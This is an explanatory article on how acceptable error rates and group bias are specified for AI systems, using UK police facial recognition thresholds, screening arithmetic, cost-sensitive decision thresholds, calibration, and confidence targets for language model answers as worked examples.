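# Acceptable Failure Rates and Bias in AI Systems: Who Decides, and How the Decision Becomes a Requirement

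## What it means to specify an acceptable failure rate

Predictive AI systems estimate, for example, whether a mole is cancerous, whether a face in a crowd belongs to a wanted person or whether a benefit claim is fraudulent, and all of them get some cases wrong. An acceptable failure rate is the share of wrong outputs that somebody has decided to tolerate. These wrong outputs are prediction failures, which can occur even when the software runs exactly as designed. They often affect some groups more than others. A system may miss more illness in women than in men, for instance, so a decision about how much failure to accept is usually also a decision about bias.

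A decision about an acceptable failure rate takes effect through a requirement, a stated and testable condition that a system must meet to be accepted. Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering concerned with working out what a system has to do and how to check that it does. *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* (Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 126 papers from before August 2023 and found that specifying requirements was among the most common difficulties in requirements engineering for AI systems.

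### Why "as accurate as possible" is not a requirement

"As accurate as possible" is useless as a condition for accepting a classifier, because no test result could show that a system had failed it. People who commission classifiers often agree on it as a goal, and Maalej, Pham and Chazette (2023), in *Tailoring Requirements Engineering for Responsible AI*, accept it as an aim for research papers and open competitions. Engineers in older fields know the problem well. The checklist in NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement* calls for tolerances on performance values and lists unverifiable words to avoid, including "maximize", "adequate" and "appropriate".

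The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also uses the word "appropriate", requiring high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy". In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) found no adopted standard, guideline or court ruling that settled what that level is. EU product law deliberately leaves the detail to technical standards, but the researchers expect the standards to leave the hard choices to the companies that build the systems.

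"As accurate as possible" also doesn't specify which errors matter. Statistical accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct, so a missed cancer counts the same as a needless referral. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer app with an advertised accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well.

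Stating a number makes the condition testable, but the number can still be arbitrary, as *KinyaMed* (2026) openly acknowledges. Its specification required the system to find at least 91% of critical cases and weighted a missed critical case as ten times worse than any other error. That ratio determined the scores at which the system acted. Neither figure had a stated source or derivation.

### The basic error measures

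Suppose a health service screens 1,000,000 people for a condition that 1,000 of them have. The system catches 90% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 900 people rightly and 9,990 wrongly, and it misses 100. (The numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical of screening for anything rare.)

A wrong flag is a false positive and a miss is a false negative. Each has its own rate, and several other fractions come out of the same four counts:

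| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate: share of true cases missed | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
| False positive rate: share of healthy people flagged | 9,990 / 999,000 | 1% |
| Precision: share of flags that are right | 900 / 10,890 | about 8% |
| Accuracy: share of all outputs that are right | 989,910 / 1,000,000 | about 99% |

Recall is the share of true cases the system finds, here 90%. A program that flagged nobody would find no true cases, yet its accuracy would be 99.9%, higher than the working system's.

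Precision is low because the base rate, the share of people screened who have the condition, is only 1 in 1,000. If 1 in 10 had it, the same system would make 90,000 right flags and 9,000 wrong ones, for a precision of 91%. A precision figure therefore means little to a buyer whose population differs from the one in the test.

Most such systems produce a score and act when it is above a decision threshold. Lowering the threshold might catch 95% of true cases while flagging 3% of healthy people, which adds 50 correct flags and 19,980 wrong ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Once someone has assigned a number to each harm, a formula can be used to choose the threshold.

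Averages can also conceal a group error gap, a difference in a failure rate between groups of people. Split the million into two equal groups, each with 500 true cases. The system could miss 20 cases in one group and 80 in the other and still report its 10% average. (Several formal definitions of fairness exist, each of which equalises a different quantity.)

A failure rate is also different from a failure frequency, which is the number of failures in a period of use and depends on how many cases the system handles. At a false positive rate of 1%, a clinic that screens 200 healthy people a week sends about two of them for needless tests. A national programme that screens a million healthy people a year sends about 27 a day. Each test needs staff, so a limit on the rate alone may leave a hospital with more false alarms than it can handle.

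### How the denominator changes the headline

Police figures on live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, show how much an error rate depends on its denominator. The Metropolitan Police's *Live facial recognition helping to make the capital safer* gives London's false alert rate as 0.0003% of more than three million faces scanned. That rate is based on ten false alerts. According to a briefing from POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, the force had 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct. As a share of alerts, the error rate is about 0.5%.

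A British Transport Police trial suggests that the choice of denominator matters. Big Brother Watch (2026), in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations*, reports that by June 2026 the force had scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations, with one false alert and no correct ones. That is a false alert rate of 0.0003% per face scanned, the same as the Metropolitan Police's headline rate, even though the system's only alert was wrong. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by late September the count had passed 500,000 faces, still with one false match and with no arrests directly from the technology. The rate per face had improved to 0.0002% because the force had scanned more people.

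The same dispute arose in Western Australia in November 2026. Police there divided nine incorrect alerts by 1,380,882 scans to get an error rate of 0.00065%, but Civil Liberties Australia contests that calculation, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (2026) reports 292 alerts. By that count, about 3% of alerts were wrong.

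The rate per face measures how likely someone who walks past the camera is to set off a false alert. An officer deciding whether to stop a person needs to know the share of alerts that are correct. Neither figure covers misses, where the system fails to identify someone on the watchlist. According to the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), a force has to measure these by putting known people, such as its own staff, on a test watchlist and seeing how often the cameras pick them up.

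The College's guidance for British forces also sets a limit on false alerts, which should stay at or below 0.1% of the people who pass the camera in most scenarios. The senior officer responsible for the deployment decides what number is acceptable. Over three million faces, 0.1% would allow 3,000 false alerts, about 300 times the number the Metropolitan Police recorded, so the limit hardly constrains the system, at least at this scale.

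Small counts make it hard to judge whether error rates differ between groups. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of London's ten false alerts involved Black people. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of passers-by were Black. If half were, and false alerts fell at random, eight or more of the ten would involve Black people about 5% of the time. If a fifth were, this would happen less than once in 10,000 times. Comparing the groups' error rates therefore requires the number of people scanned in each group, as well as each group's share of the false alerts.

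### From "correct" to "acceptable": the proposal of Maalej, Pham and Chazette

Maalej and colleagues want a system's stakeholders to negotiate, for each use, which metrics matter and what values they will accept. To organise the discussion, they offer a metamodel, a diagram of what a team has to settle and how those things are linked. Maalej (2023) presents the same diagram in a talk, *How Can Software Engineering solve the “AI Dilemma”?* The diagram connects a quality of the system, such as accuracy, to prediction failures, their types and frequency, and the associated risks or hazards. It also includes evaluation metrics, their importance, and the acceptable value of a metric, which corresponds to a quality level for a particular release.

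In the screening example, the failure types are missed cases and needless referrals, which occur 100 and 9,990 times per round, respectively. The hazard of a missed case is late treatment, and the hazards of a needless referral are anxiety, further tests and longer queues. If the team judges late treatment to be far worse, recall becomes the more important metric, and the acceptable value might be a recall of at least 90% with no more than 10,000 needless referrals per round.

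Five questions guide the analysis. In paraphrase:

1. What types of prediction failure can occur, when, how often and why?
2. Which metrics matter most, and so deserve optimising, and why?
3. What does each type of failure cost, or put at risk?
4. When are particular failures, and the biases that result, acceptable, and to whom? At what average rate, at what frequencies, and in which legal, social and user context?
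5. Can the team break a metric down by use case or task, for example to optimise for the most important classes instead of the average?

The fourth question is the hardest. A health service may find 9,990 needless referrals acceptable, but the people who lose a week's sleep over them may disagree, and the 100 people whose illness was missed would want a different threshold. The question also separates rate from frequency and treats bias as part of acceptability, whereas many teams would check for bias later. It doesn't include a rule for what to do when the people consulted disagree.

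For the factual part of the work, Maalej and colleagues point to failure analysis as practised in aerospace, nuclear power and medical devices. Failure mode analysis traces the effects of each way a part can fail, and fault tree analysis works back from an accident to its possible causes. Both would need adjusting for AI. What counts as acceptable may also depend on what is achievable elsewhere, the cost of development and whether a human can take over doubtful cases. Because people's stated preferences can differ from what they do, the team may need to interview users and also observe them or run A/B tests, which compare two versions in use.

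It is often unreasonable to ask for an exact figure early in a project, so Maalej and colleagues suggest quality levels, which are bands similar to the energy labels on refrigerators. Level 8 means 80–89.9%, Level 9 means above 90% and Level 10 means above 98%. In their example, the first release must reach Level 8 for precision and Level 9 for recall, and the second must reach one level higher on each.

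For the screening programme, a modest-sounding level can be demanding. With 900 correct flags, a precision of 80% allows only 225 wrong ones, so the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.02%. The bands work poorly, though, where errors are rare and cases are many. If the same scale were applied to the share of healthy people whom the system correctly does not flag, 99% and 99.999% would both be Level 10, even though the first means 9,990 wrong flags and the second about 10.

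Maalej and colleagues leave open which levels are reasonable for which qualities. They base their proposal mainly on their own observations and experience, and call for case studies and user studies to evaluate it. The proposal is best read as a good agenda for a meeting to set limits, and there is not yet evidence that such meetings produce better limits.

### What zero failures can prove

Once a team has chosen a limit, it has to show that the system meets it, and a test with no failures proves less than it seems to. If no failure occurs in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

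If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, the test would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

Drug safety researchers use the rule routinely. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients, enough to put the rate of liver problems below 2.4 per 1,000 if none appeared. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30 and also recommends considering how thoroughly anyone looked for failures, which applies equally to software. The trials also need to be independent, so a thousand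 photographs of the same fifty people do not count as a thousand trials.

The rule requires very large samples when a condition is rare. To show with 95% confidence that the screening system misses no more than 1 in 1,000 true cases, a tester needs about 3,000 true cases, and the system must detect all of them. If 1 person in 1,000 has the condition, finding that many cases means screening about three million people. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If 150 of the 3,000 cases come from a minority group, detecting all of them shows only that the group's miss rate is at most 2%, which is 20 times the overall limit.

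The Metropolitan Police says its officers have arrested nobody because of a false alert, a claim that rests on ten false alerts. Ten is too few for the approximation, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26% on the share of false alerts that lead to an arrest. The record is therefore consistent with any rate from zero to about one arrest for every four false alerts.

### Who should pick the number

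The arithmetic can be used to work out what a proposed limit would mean and how much testing it would take, but people still have to choose the limit. One view is that the acceptable rate is whatever results from minimising the total expected harm from all errors. A second is that a system is good enough once it fails less often than the people or the older process it would replace. A third, based on equality law, is that errors may not fall too unequally on protected groups without a justification. A fourth is that the provider, the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market, should set its own limit and justify it. A fifth is that the decision belongs to the people who use the system and those about whom it makes predictions. Some critics oppose setting any limit for certain uses, because they hold that no failure rate is acceptable there, however low.

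## A worked case: the match threshold of the British police face search

In September 2024, British police chiefs raised the match threshold of the software that forces use to search custody photographs. A review had found that the software produced more wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. The higher threshold reduced this bias but also reduced the number of leads, and the chiefs reversed the change a month later.

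### How a search works

The search, officially called retrospective facial recognition, begins after a crime with a picture of somebody the police cannot name. POST lists CCTV, mobile phones and social media among the sources. Software compares this probe image with the custody photographs in the Police National Database. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, put the number of photographs at more than 19 million. The software scores each pair for similarity and returns the most similar faces as a ranked list. An operator reviews the list and passes likely matches to the investigating officer. The search can also help to identify missing or dead people, according to a government factsheet, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025).

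The list is limited by a maximum length and by a match threshold, the lowest similarity score at which a face is included. Without a threshold, every search returns a full list. If the person in the picture has no custody photograph, every face on that list is wrong. A high threshold leaves most of those lists empty, but it also empties some lists that would have contained the right person, because a true match can get a low score if the picture is bad.

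### What the laboratory measured

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the software, made by Cognitec, and published the results in December 2025 in *Facial recognition technology tests* (2025). The laboratory recruited 401 volunteers from the Police Cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. It photographed them in custody style, with a smartphone and with ordinary cameras, and the volunteers also took selfies. Their reference photographs went into a database of about 180,000 custody images of some 116,000 people, with roughly equal numbers of men and women from three ethnic groups.

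The test consisted of 3,513 searches with a true match in the database and 3,914 without one. With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513. Finding the right face was easy, at least with pictures this good. The difficulty was in recognising that the right face wasn't there, and for that the threshold matters a great deal, as the results in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) show:

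| Threshold | Correct matches: Asian / Black / white | False positives: Asian / Black / white | False positives: Black women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.9% / 86.9% / 91.3% | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 99.2% / 96.8% / 96.9% | 0.2% / 0.6% / 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% / 99.2% / 98.7% | 4.0% / 5.5% / 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 100.0% / 99.8% / 99.7% | 43.7% / 51.0% / 11.6% | 71.6% |

The rate of correct matches is calculated over the searches with a true match in the database, and the rate of false positives over the searches without one.

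At 0.80 the groups hardly differ in correct matches but differ enormously in false positives. The ethnic averages also hide a gap between the sexes, since the rate for Black men was only 0.4%. (The ratio between Black and white subjects, well over 100 to 1, is much less certain than the difference. The white rate has a standard error as large as the rate itself, which is about what a single false match would produce.)

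At 0.90 there are no false positives, so the gap in false positive rates disappears, but correct-match rates differ between groups and are lowest for Black men, at 83.0%. A requirement of equal false positive rates would therefore favour 0.90, while a requirement of equal correct-match rates would favour 0.80. At 0.85 Black and white subjects have almost the same correct-match rate, and the laboratory judged the differences in false positives too small to assess as statistically significant. However, police cannot assume that 0.85 will work as well on blurred CCTV stills, because the volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp and well posed. The laboratory warns that worse images can shift the scores, so police may have to tune the threshold to each use.

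### Who bears each error

A false positive directly harms someone who once had a custody photograph taken and now appears as a possible suspect in an unrelated crime. The person in the probe image is not in the database and is not directly harmed. Most of the faces the software returns share the sex and ethnicity of the person in the probe image, so the high false positive rate for images of Black women mainly affects other Black women.

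A miss harms the victim of the crime or the family of a missing person, and may well benefit the suspect. The lower correct-match rate for Black subjects at a threshold of 0.90 therefore mainly disadvantages people who need the police to identify a Black suspect or a missing Black person. The two gaps harm different people, so closing one does not compensate those harmed by the other.

The burden also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory reweighted its results at a threshold of 0.70 to match different populations of suspects. Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked wrong candidates when each group was searched for equally often, and 9% when searches were in proportion to arrests. The mix of people searched for can therefore matter more than the bias of the algorithm, as the laboratory concludes. But Black women made up only about 1% of arrests across the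 six groups, so their share of the wrong candidates was still about nine times their share of the searches. White men accounted for 69% of arrests and 29% of wrong candidates.

Neither percentage applies directly to the national system. The test database held equal numbers from each group, and the real one is about 100 times larger, so each search has many more chances to return a lookalike. If custody photographs follow the pattern of arrests, most of the extra faces belong to white men, and the gap between groups could be quite different.

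### What "no false positives" can support

The laboratory recorded no false positives in 3,914 searches at a threshold of 0.90. If the searches were independent, the rule of three would put the true rate below about 0.08% with 95% confidence. They weren't independent, because the 401 volunteers supplied nearly ten searches each, and a volunteer with a close lookalike in the database is likely to match that lookalike in several pictures.

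The results at 0.80 indicate how much the dependence between searches matters. If the 3,914 searches were independent, a false positive rate of 2.7% would have a standard error of about 0.26 percentage points. The laboratory reports 0.5 percentage points, roughly twice as much, so the searches carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On that basis, the upper bound on the false positive rate at 0.90 is about 0.3%. If each volunteer counts only once, it is 0.75%. Over 100,000 searches for people who are not in the database, these two bounds allow for 300 and 750 false matches, compared with 80 if all the searches were independent.

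The evidence is even weaker for Black women, because the test included only 60. Counting each woman once gives an upper bound of about 5% on their false positive rate. The laboratory also left out comparisons between a pair of identical twins, whose scores were as high as those of typical true matches. These limits don't suggest that 0.90 is a bad setting, but "no false positives" is the result of one test on one fairly small database. It doesn't guarantee that the system will avoid false positives for Black women, who had the most to gain from the higher threshold.

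### Three ways to count as "equitable"

The laboratory treats a system as equitable if it meets any one of these conditions:

- Performance does not vary between groups, for example because there are no false positives at the threshold in use.
- Performance varies, but the variation is not statistically significant.
- The variation is inconsequential for the person concerned in the operational setting.

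At a threshold of 0.90, the no-variation condition holds for false positives but fails for correct matches. The significance condition is easier to pass with a smaller test. At 0.85, the false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women. With only 60 Black women in the sample, that difference could be due to chance, but a test with thousands might show that it was real.

The condition about consequences is the most sensible of the three in principle, and the hardest to apply. Suppose a woman's photograph comes 140th on a list of 200, an operator dismisses it and she never hears of it. A difference between groups in how often that happens may not matter much, but it matters a lot if a detective turns up at her door. The algorithm's output is the same in both cases, so checking the condition requires evidence about what officers do next. The laboratory excluded operators'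 decisions from its evaluation. It identified a potential impact on people in the database but did not decide whether that impact was inconsequential.

There is little evidence about what officers do next. According to police documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. Nobody knows how many people officers had questioned after a wrong match. The condition also doesn't set a number or specify who judges whether it is met. A testable version might cap the number of innocent people whom officers question per 100,000 searches, with the same cap for every group.

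### Raising the threshold, and lowering it again

Forces have had the face search since 2014. An update in 2021 increased correct matches sevenfold, but Home Office tests in 2022 showed more false positives for women than for men. Police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024, and their national council ordered a higher threshold. According to the council's documents, the change significantly reduced the impact of bias by race, age and sex, but it also cut the share of searches returning a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the council reversed its order the following month.

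The share of searches that returned a list fell by three-quarters, from 56% to 14%. This is far larger than any fall in the laboratory's figures for correct matches, and it has two possible explanations. One is that most of the lost lists contained only wrong faces. If police pictures were as good as the laboratory's and the new threshold was 0.90, the system would have kept 92% of true matches. A return rate of 14% would then mean that only about 15 searches in 100 were for somebody in the database. About 41 of the 56 lists that the old setting produced per 100 searches would have contained only wrong faces, and detectives would have lost about one real lead per 100 searches under the higher threshold.

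Alternatively, real probe images may be so much worse than the volunteers' photographs that many true matches score below the higher threshold. In that case the complaint was justified, and the change discarded genuine leads. Both explanations probably hold to some degree. Checking a sample of the discarded leads to see how many were right could have shown how much each explanation contributed. Wilding and Boffey report no such check, and without one the drop from 56% to 14% shows that the lists got shorter but doesn't establish a loss of operational value.

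The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use, but published figures give some indication. The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* reports that the operational setting finds the true match in over 99% of searches, which in the laboratory's results requires a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post from a seller of face-comparison software, cites inspectors' figures showing that 74% of 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. That share is much closer to 56% than to 14%, although the count may include searches of other databases.

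### The police defence and the critics' reply

Police argue that it makes sense to accept many wrong candidates at the lower threshold because the list is only a starting point. Removing a wrong face takes a trained operator some time, but a missing face may leave a rapist unidentified. The Home Office told Wilding and Boffey that humans are involved at every step and that trained officers review results before anyone acts on them. According to its summary, police are confident that their training and procedures protect the public from the bias. Lord Hogan-Howe, a former head of the Metropolitan Police, argued instead that the technology can fail but is far better at spotting people than any individual is, in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2025).

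That comparison is relevant to whether police should use the software at all, but it doesn't help them choose between two thresholds, because the software beats a human at both.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, asked whether the technology becomes useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. He called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and pointed out that wrong matches also waste police time. The APCC, the association of the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, said in a statement that the absence of known harm was due more to luck than design.

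Critics also objected to the secrecy. Ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, and the final report arrived in April 2025 and was updated for publication that October. The data protection regulator learned of the problem only in late November 2025, according to the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). For more than a year, neither the people who bore the false positives nor the regulator responsible for their data could object to the setting.

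The police defence depends on the quality of the review. On 11 November 2026, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces, provided some evidence about that quality in a report on retrospective searches. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of a Guardian article, some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence and not evidence, and some acted on possible matches without enough corroboration. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a result that they took inappropriate investigative action. Users also submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces.

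These findings undercut the claim that review reliably removes the software's errors, though they don't show that review usually fails, and the summary gives no failure rate. The government had asked the inspectorate to examine whether the bias had affected anyone, but CaraComp reports that forces do not always log their searches, which makes anyone affected hard to trace. Inspectors also found custody images that forces should have deleted, so some of the people exposed to false positives should not have been in the database.

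### How live cameras differ

A custody search compares one picture with millions of photographs, while live face recognition compares thousands of passers-by with a watchlist. Anyone the live system misidentifies is nearby, so officers may stop them within moments. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, says officers detained him for 30 minutes after cameras in London misidentified him, and he brought a legal case against the Metropolitan Police.

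Essex Police paused its live facial recognition cameras after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The national custody search, however, stayed in service while the Home Office prepared a replacement.

As with errors per face and errors per alert on live cameras, the custody search's error rate depends on what is counted. At a threshold of 0.80, 2.7% of the laboratory's searches for people who were not in the database produced a false positive. Each search involved about 180,000 comparisons, so a vendor could truthfully advertise the same result as an error rate of roughly 0.000015% per comparison.

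A detective needs to know what share of the returned lists are wrong, which depends on how often the person is in the database. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for Black women, 200 of whom are in the database. At a threshold of 0.80, the system would return about 199 lists that include the right person and 79 that contain only wrong faces. For white women, the figures would be about 197 and 1. An officer who had learned from searches for white suspects that the lists are nearly always right would trust the lists for Black women far too much.

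### The replacement and the planned law

The laboratory has also tested the replacement algorithm, from the company Idemia. In December 2025 the Home Office described it as having "no statistically significant bias" and expected it to enter service in 2026. By November 2026 the department was calling it "without bias" in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), and had moved its availability to 2027. The later wording is stronger, but a test that finds no significant difference can still miss a real one, and how large a difference it could miss depends on how many people took part.

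A better algorithm may make the trade-off much less severe, but it will still have a threshold, and someone will again have to decide where to set it, as in September 2024. The Home Office says the test results will inform the new national service's operational settings and the training of its operators.

The government announced plans on 4 November 2026 for a law that would govern the police face search. The plans include a statutory code of practice and an independent watchdog, which could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology. Police technologies would need rigorous independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) extends the framework to other public bodies. The announcement doesn't specify how large a difference between groups would count as bias,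 or at which threshold a tester should measure it. On the laboratory's figures, the present system could pass a test of false positives at a threshold of 0.90 and fail the same test at 0.80.

William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plans but found them short on detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked who would determine the "efficacy and acceptability" of each application. The government has promised the details in a Police Reform Bill.

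## The view that the acceptable rate is the one with the lowest expected cost

Decision theorists hold that no error rate is acceptable or unacceptable in itself. So do researchers in cost-sensitive learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with errors of unequal harm. A 10% miss rate may be far too high for one system and needlessly low for another, depending on how much harm a miss does and what avoiding one would involve, usually extra false alarms. On this view, a team should assign a cost to each kind of error, make the decision with the lowest expected cost in each case, and accept whatever error rates result.

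Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, allows costs to be measured in units other than money, such as wasted time or the severity of an illness. He also points out that it can be rational to act as if something is true when it is probably false. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a patient has cancer with probability *p*. If the doctors order a biopsy, the only possible error is a false positive, which has probability 1 − *p*. If they do nothing, the only possible error is a false negative, which has probability *p*. Call the costs of the two errors *C*(FP) and *C*(FN). The biopsy has the lower expected cost when

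(1 − *p*) × *C*(FP) < *p* × *C*(FN)

Adding *p* × *C*(FP) to both sides gives *C*(FP) < *p* × (*C*(FP) + *C*(FN)), so the doctors should act when

*p* > *C*(FP) / (*C*(FP) + *C*(FN))

Each cost is how much more harm the error does than the right decision would have done in the same case. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

If a missed cancer is 50 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold for investigating is 1/51, or about 2%. Doctors should then investigate patients who are almost 98% likely to be healthy. If a wrongful punishment is 10 times worse than a wrongful release, the threshold for punishing is 10/11, or about 91%. The ratio of wrongful releases to wrongful punishments need not be 10 to 1, because it also depends on how many of the accused are guilty and how good the evidence is.

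Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's card example, the bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% of the amount if it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above 40%, and a $1,000 payment if the chance is above about 4%.

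Teams can easily miscount costs and profits. Elkan criticises the cost table in a widely used German credit dataset, which charges the bank 5 for lending to a defaulter and 1 for rejecting a good customer. The 5 is a real loss but the 1 is forgone profit, so the two figures have different baselines. This inconsistency does not change the threshold here, and the bank should lend when repayment is more than 5/6 (83%) likely. But a team that also credited the bank with the profit on good loans would count that profit twice, and the threshold would fall to 5/7 (71%).

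### The error rates that follow

In the earlier screening example, where 1 person in 1,000 was sick, lowering the threshold would cause about 400 more false alarms for each extra case found. If a miss is 50 times worse than a false alarm, those false alarms would do more harm than finding the extra case would prevent, so the programme's miss rate of 10% is acceptable.

If the same software is used on a million people of whom 1 in 10 is sick, the same change finds 5,000 more cases and also causes 18,000 more false alarms, fewer than four for each extra case. The 10% miss rate is now too high, although neither the software nor the cost ratio has changed. On this view, a requirement such as "recall of at least 90%" therefore makes sense only for a particular population.

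### Why the probabilities have to be calibrated

The formula works only with calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 2% of the patients who get a score of 2% have cancer. Many systems produce scores that aren't probabilities. A similarity score of 0.80 in the police face search does not mean an 80% chance of a true match, so nobody can calculate that threshold from the costs alone.

Other scores look like probabilities but are too extreme. Elkan gives the example of naive Bayes, a simple, older classifier that tends to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The remedy is to find by experiment which score corresponds to the desired probability. *Machine Learning Based Prediction of Imminent ICP Insults During Neurocritical Care*, a study of dangerous rises in pressure inside the skull after brain injury, reports that its models had moderate to poor calibration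 and warns that the threshold derived from the costs may be wrong for such models.

Recalibrating a model can greatly change how many unnecessary interventions it avoids. *Explainable, modality-adaptive radiomics for MGMT methylation prediction in high-grade glioma* used scans to predict a chemical marker in brain tumours. At a threshold of 0.575, the original model avoided 4.5 unnecessary interventions per 100 patients compared with treating everyone. After the researchers rescaled its probabilities, it avoided about 13.6 at the same threshold.

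A calibrated model can also become miscalibrated in a new population. Elkan derives a correction for a change in base rate, assuming that sick people look the same in both populations, and so do healthy people. A patient with a 2% chance of illness where 1 person in 1,000 is sick would have a 69% chance where 1 in 10 is sick. A hospital that kept using the 2% figure would badly underestimate the patient's risk.

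Poor calibration for one group is a form of bias that can't be seen in the cost ratio. Suppose a system gives a score of 2% to women whose true chance of cancer is 4%, but scores men correctly. If the threshold is 2% for everybody, doctors will investigate women only above a true risk of 4%. That threshold is right if a missed cancer is 24 times as bad as a false alarm, whereas the men's threshold implies a ratio of 49. In effect, the hospital would count a woman's missed cancer as about half as bad as a man's, even though its written policy had one ratio for both.

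### Decision curves in medicine

Medical researchers use the same reasoning to test whether a prediction model is worth using. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin introduced the method in 2006. It calculates a model's net benefit at a threshold probability *t*:

net benefit = true positives / *n* − (false positives / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

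Here *n* is the number of people, and *t* / (1 − *t*) is the exchange rate between the two errors, which is 1/50 if a miss is 50 times worse than a false alarm. The original screening programme, with 900 true positives and 9,990 false ones, has a net benefit of 900 − 9,990/50, or about 700 per million, which is as good as finding 700 sick people with no false alarms. The lower threshold gives about 351. Flagging nobody gives zero, and flagging everybody gives about −18,980.

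A decision curve plots a model's net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities, alongside the net benefit of treating everybody and of treating nobody. A model whose curve falls below either of these is worse than having no model, however accurate it is. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* reports that several recent guidelines for reporting medical prediction models, including TRIPOD+AI, recommend or at least mention the method.

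### Abstention

Instead of acting or doing nothing, a system can sometimes abstain and pass the case to a person, which has its own cost. If every error costs 1 and abstaining costs *d*, the system should abstain when its best answer has a probability below 1 − *d* of being correct. Researchers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow.

With unequal costs, there are two thresholds. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed cancer 50 and a specialist's review 0.2, and *p* is the chance of cancer. Doing nothing has the lowest expected cost when 50*p* is below 0.2, or *p* is below 0.4%. Going straight to a biopsy has the lowest expected cost when 1 − *p* is below 0.2, or *p* is above 80%. Between these thresholds, a specialist should review the case.

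This calculation assumes that the specialist is always right. A specialist who misses 1 cancer in 20 adds an expected cost of 0.25 for a patient with a 10% chance of cancer, which is more than the cost of the review itself. Human review can be a good way to handle doubtful cases, but a team that understates its cost and ignores its errors will refer too many of them.

### Confidence targets for language models

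Language models can also abstain by answering "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep making things up partly because the usual tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it reviewed marked each answer right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance, so a model that guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that abstains.

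Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the question itself. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*). If the model has a probability *q* of being right, the expected score for answering is

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t* / (1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

This is positive exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. Targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.) The target *t* is the same cost-ratio threshold as before, with a wrong answer as the false positive and a withheld right answer as the false negative.

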